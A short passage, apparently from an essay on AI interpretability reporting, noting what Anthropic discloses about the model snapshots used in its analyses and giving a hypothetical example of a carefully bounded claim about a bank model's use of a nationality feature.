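Anthropic already discloses some details of which model versions it analysed. It reports that it trained its sparse autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on one snapshot of the model and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, it warns that its internal analyses used early versions, whose behaviour may not fully represent that of the final model.

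For the bank's model, a claim that meets these conditions might read: "We drew 200 applications at random from those received in 2025 on which the nationality feature was active. Switching the feature off lowered the score for 'reject' in all 200, while switching off random features of similar strength did not. We are 95% confident that this effect is missing in fewer than 1.5% of such applications. We did not test whether the model uses nationality in other ways."
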